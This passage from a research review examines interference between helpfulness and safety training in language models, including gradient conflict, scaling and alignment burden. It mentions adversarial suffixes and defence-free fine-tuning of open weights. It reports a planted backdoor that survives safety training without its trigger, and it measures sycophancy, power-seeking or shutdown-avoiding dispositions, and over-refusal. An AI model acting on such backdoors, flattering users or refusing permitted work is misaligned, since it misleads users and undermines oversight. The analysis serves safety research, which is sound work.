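Training the model on a few safety examples after it learns the new task is a strong alternative. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that 10 safety examples reduced attack success to 0% after training on 100 harmless instructions, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. This repair may make the model refuse harmless requests, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues included it among their baselines.

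The main experiments on these defences all used supervised fine-tuning, so their effect during reinforcement learning or long agent tasks is unknown. *SafeAnchor* also tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply. With SafeAnchor, the model refused 78.4% of requests containing these suffixes, compared with 54.6% with SafeGrad, but the attack ran for only 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also fine-tune it without the training-time defences.

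## Whether larger models suffer less interference

Most experiments on gradient conflict in language models used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. If interference between objectives fades as models grow, many of the methods tested on small models address a problem that is minor in larger ones.

### Reasons to expect less

A larger model has more weights with which to treat different prompts differently. In the one-weight model, with a helpfulness loss of $(x-1)^2$ and a safety loss of $x^2$, joint training leaves both losses at 0.25. Suppose a second weight $y$ affects only responses to harmful requests, so that the safety loss becomes $(x+y)^2$. Joint training can then reach $x = 1$, $y = -1$, where both losses are zero, so the second weight removes the negative transfer. The gradients still conflict along the way. At $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$, they are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, with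 a cosine of −0.71.

Larger models may also be better at recognising harmful requests. Bai and colleagues measured how far a model's activations for a prompt lay from its activations for ordinary helpfulness prompts. Detecting harmful prompts by this distance was more accurate in larger models. Strong gradient conflict in a model's final layer requires opposing targets on prompts that the model represents similarly, so better separation between harmful and ordinary prompts should reduce conflict there.

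### Reasons for doubt

Extra weights do not prevent interference between two tasks if both rely on the same features. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on a very different one, using 24 such pairs. Performance on the second task generally fell, and fell further when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance.

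A more capable model may also exploit its reward more thoroughly, at the expense of whatever the reward leaves out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied GRPO on mathematics and found negative interference, in which learning some problems lowers success on others. The interference was greater in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a smaller one. After training, the larger model could do worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter model when both had many attempts at each problem. All the problems shared one reward, so this is only indirect evidence about conflict between helpfulness and safety.

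### Early results on alignment costs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The prompt typically lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests, but larger models did about as well with or without it. A prompt does not change the weights, so gradient conflict cannot explain the lower scores. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models.

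Bai and colleagues then used RLHF to train models across the same range to be helpful and harmless. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. When the test prompts contained no worked examples, training lowered the small models' accuracy but raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as they had before training. Training also lowered small models' scores on a Python test and raised large models' scores.

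These models differed in more than size. Almost all of the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgements about text unlike their own. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The comparison included no version trained on helpfulness alone, so the results cannot show how much of the small models' loss came from combining two objectives.

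A closer test comes from the reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Tanwar and Atanasova's results from small reward models may therefore not hold for large ones.

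Bai and colleagues also varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100%, keeping the total at 42,000. Larger models did well on both objectives over a wider range of mixtures, but their average accuracy dropped more steeply near 0% and 100%. Size seems to help a model learn both objectives from a mixture, but it does not make up for missing data on one of them.

### Model size relative to data

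Translation allows a cleaner comparison of joint and separate training. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models on one language pair or on several, and measured interference as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}}$$

where both losses are on test data for the same language pair. If the loss is 2.0 after separate training and 2.1 after joint training, $\mathcal{I}$ is −5%. A positive value means that joint training helped.

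In one comparison, translation from English to Spanish had about 15 million training examples and made up 20% of the data. Interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. It disappeared at 176 million, and joint training clearly helped at about 704 million.

The size at which interference disappears depends on the amount of data. The 176-million-parameter model trained on 15.2 million Spanish examples had nearly the same interference curve as the 44-million-parameter model trained on 3.8 million. Both have about 12 parameters per example. Enlarging the model and the dataset together might therefore not reduce interference.

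Developers often sample rare languages more heavily than their share of the data. Shaham and colleagues also found that a widely used setting for this caused avoidable interference in their two larger models. They suggest that such poor settings may explain some earlier reports of severe interference.

Translation is also an easier case than helpfulness and safety, because a token at the start of each example specifies the output language, while borderline requests have no marker to indicate whether the model should answer or refuse.

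Later studies mostly agree that larger models suffer less interference, but they also cover tasks that do not necessarily conflict. *ATLAS* (2025) examined how training on one language affects another and found that pairs that interfered in small models interfered less in larger ones. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters on instruction following, summarisation and mathematics. As the amount of non-English data grew, the smaller model's performance fluctuated more under joint training than under separate training.

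Small models can also benefit from joint training. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), learning two arithmetic operations together reduced the minimum model size 3.6-fold compared with learning addition alone. The jointly trained models developed a more structured representation of numbers. The benefit depended on the tasks being compatible, not just varied.

### The effort needed to correct a model

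Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size. He defines the alignment burden as the amount of a resource, such as training compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For a risk $r$ and a model with $N$ parameters, he models the burden as

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

If the compute available for corrections grows in proportion to $N$, scaling helps when $\alpha_r$ is below 1, but corrections take up a growing share of that compute when $\alpha_r$ is above 1.

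Canale tested this in a pilot with preregistered methods and decision rules. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with LoRA and counted the examples each needed to reach the target. Accuracy on MMLU had to stay within two points of its starting value. The dispositions test covers topics such as seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a view the user has just stated. The intervals in the table account for the number of analyses he ran.

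| Behaviour to correct | Target | Compute exponent | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, correcting a model ten times as large takes about three times as much compute. Training on each example takes ten times as much compute, so the larger model needs only about 30% as many examples.

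The advantage of size was smaller among the larger models. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the fitted exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions, and the data do not exclude an exponent near 1 for the largest models. Larger models also started closer to the target for false answers. Before training, 53% of the smallest model's answers were false, compared with 12% of the largest model's. When the target was instead half the starting error, the exponent for false answers was 0.57, but the interval was too wide to classify it.

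Canale added two training runs at 72 billion parameters, which lowered the exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, but the result remained undetermined. The result for removing a backdoor, a planted response to a trigger phrase, was also undetermined in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the safety data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but without the trigger in the data, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

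#### Why burden is not interference

Alignment burden is how hard it is to train a model for one objective, while interference is how much worse the model does on that objective because it is also trained for another. Larger models might need fewer safety examples because they learn more from each one, even if each example damages helpfulness as much as it would in a smaller model. A behaviour could also be very hard to correct even if correcting it harms nothing else.

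Canale corrected one behaviour at a time and used general ability only as a limit, so the exponents cannot be used to compare joint with separate training. In the pilot, the smallest model lost general ability during correction and met the target within the two-point limit in only one of six runs on false answers and dispositions. This resembles the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues saw in small models. Training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Those averages cover all model sizes, so they do not show whether the benefit grows with scale.

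### Why smaller cosines can mislead

The measured cosine between helpfulness and safety gradients can be closer to zero in a larger model even if the true conflict is the same. Cosines between random directions are typically a tenth as large in a model with 100 times as many weights, and noise in the gradients can also pull measured cosines towards zero.

Suppose the true cosine between two rewards' gradients is −0.5 in a small model and in one with ten times as many weights, and every true gradient has length 1. If noise adds 3 to each gradient's squared length in the small model, the measured cosine is about $-0.5/4 = -0.125$. If each additional weight contributes as much noise as the existing ones, noise adds 30 in the larger model, and the measured cosine is about $-0.5/31 = -0.016$. The measured conflict is almost eight times smaller in the larger model, although the true conflict is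 the same.

Cosines between batches of the same objective would be about 0.25 in the small model and 0.032 in the large one. Dividing the cosine between objectives by these values gives −0.5 in both models, so the difference in their raw cosines would not show that the large model has less conflict. The 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model had a smaller raw cosine than the 1-billion-parameter model, but the two cannot be properly compared without within-task values for the smaller one.

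### Over-refusal and harmful compliance in deployed models

Developers' system cards, which document the testing of new models, often report both errors that a poor compromise would produce. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response and the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused. Both sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model once without added instructions and once with claude.ai's standing instructions.

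| Model | Harmless responses, no instructions | Over-refusal, no instructions | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Both kinds of error are rare on these prompts, so training for helpfulness and safety did not require a large compromise between them. But over-refusal is so close to zero that the test can hardly detect further improvement, and harder borderline prompts might reveal more errors.

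Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 had the fewest over-refusals and the most harmful responses. This may reflect a trade-off, but most of its gap to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. On those questions, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. The grading was deliberately strict and often counted this as a failure. Adding the claude.ai instructions cut harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%. The weights were the same in both tests, so differences this large can arise without any difference in training.

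Newer models can also improve on both measures at once. In a later summary of its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) compares two of its small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, on 61 harmful coding requests and 61 permitted ones, with ten runs of each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. The summary gives no parameter counts, so the improvement could come from better training, a larger network or both.

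The refusal rates do not rise steadily across Anthropic's range either. Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% of the harmful requests, the more capable Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% in its own system card, so a difference of two points between reports may mean little.

None of these figures measures negative transfer, because they include no model trained on one objective alone. Anthropic has suitable models for comparison, the "helpful-only" variants with reduced harmlessness training that it uses to test for dangerous capabilities. Publishing general ability scores for these variants and the standard models at several sizes would show whether harmlessness training reduces general ability less in larger models.

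### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would measure the harm from joint training and the conflict between gradients in the same runs:

1. Choose one model family with at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100. Canale recommends Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on the same data in the same order. Qwen2.5 extends to 72 billion, but its sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.
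2. At each size, train one model for helpfulness, one for safety and one for both. Give the joint model all the examples that the other two receive, so that neither objective loses data.
3. Tune the learning rate for every run and try several weights in the joint runs. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
4. Calculate Shaham and colleagues' measure $\mathcal{I}$ for each objective. Report it separately for everyday, borderline and clearly harmful prompts, along with over-refusal and harmful compliance. A model trained only for safety can do well by refusing everything, so its safety score alone is a poor baseline.
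5. Measure gradients at matched stages of training, and report the corrected cosines and the lengths of the true gradients.
6. Run the whole comparison once with a fixed amount of data and once with data that grows in proportion to model size.

Interference $\mathcal{I}$ can be negative, zero or positive, so researchers should fit the trend to $\mathcal{I}$ itself, not its logarithm. If $\mathcal{I}$ rises towards zero as models grow while the corrected cosine stays the same, the same conflict does less harm in larger models. If both move towards zero, the gradients have become less opposed. If the improvement appears only when the amount of data is fixed, it depends on the ratio of parameters to data, and developers who increase both together should not expect interference to disappear.
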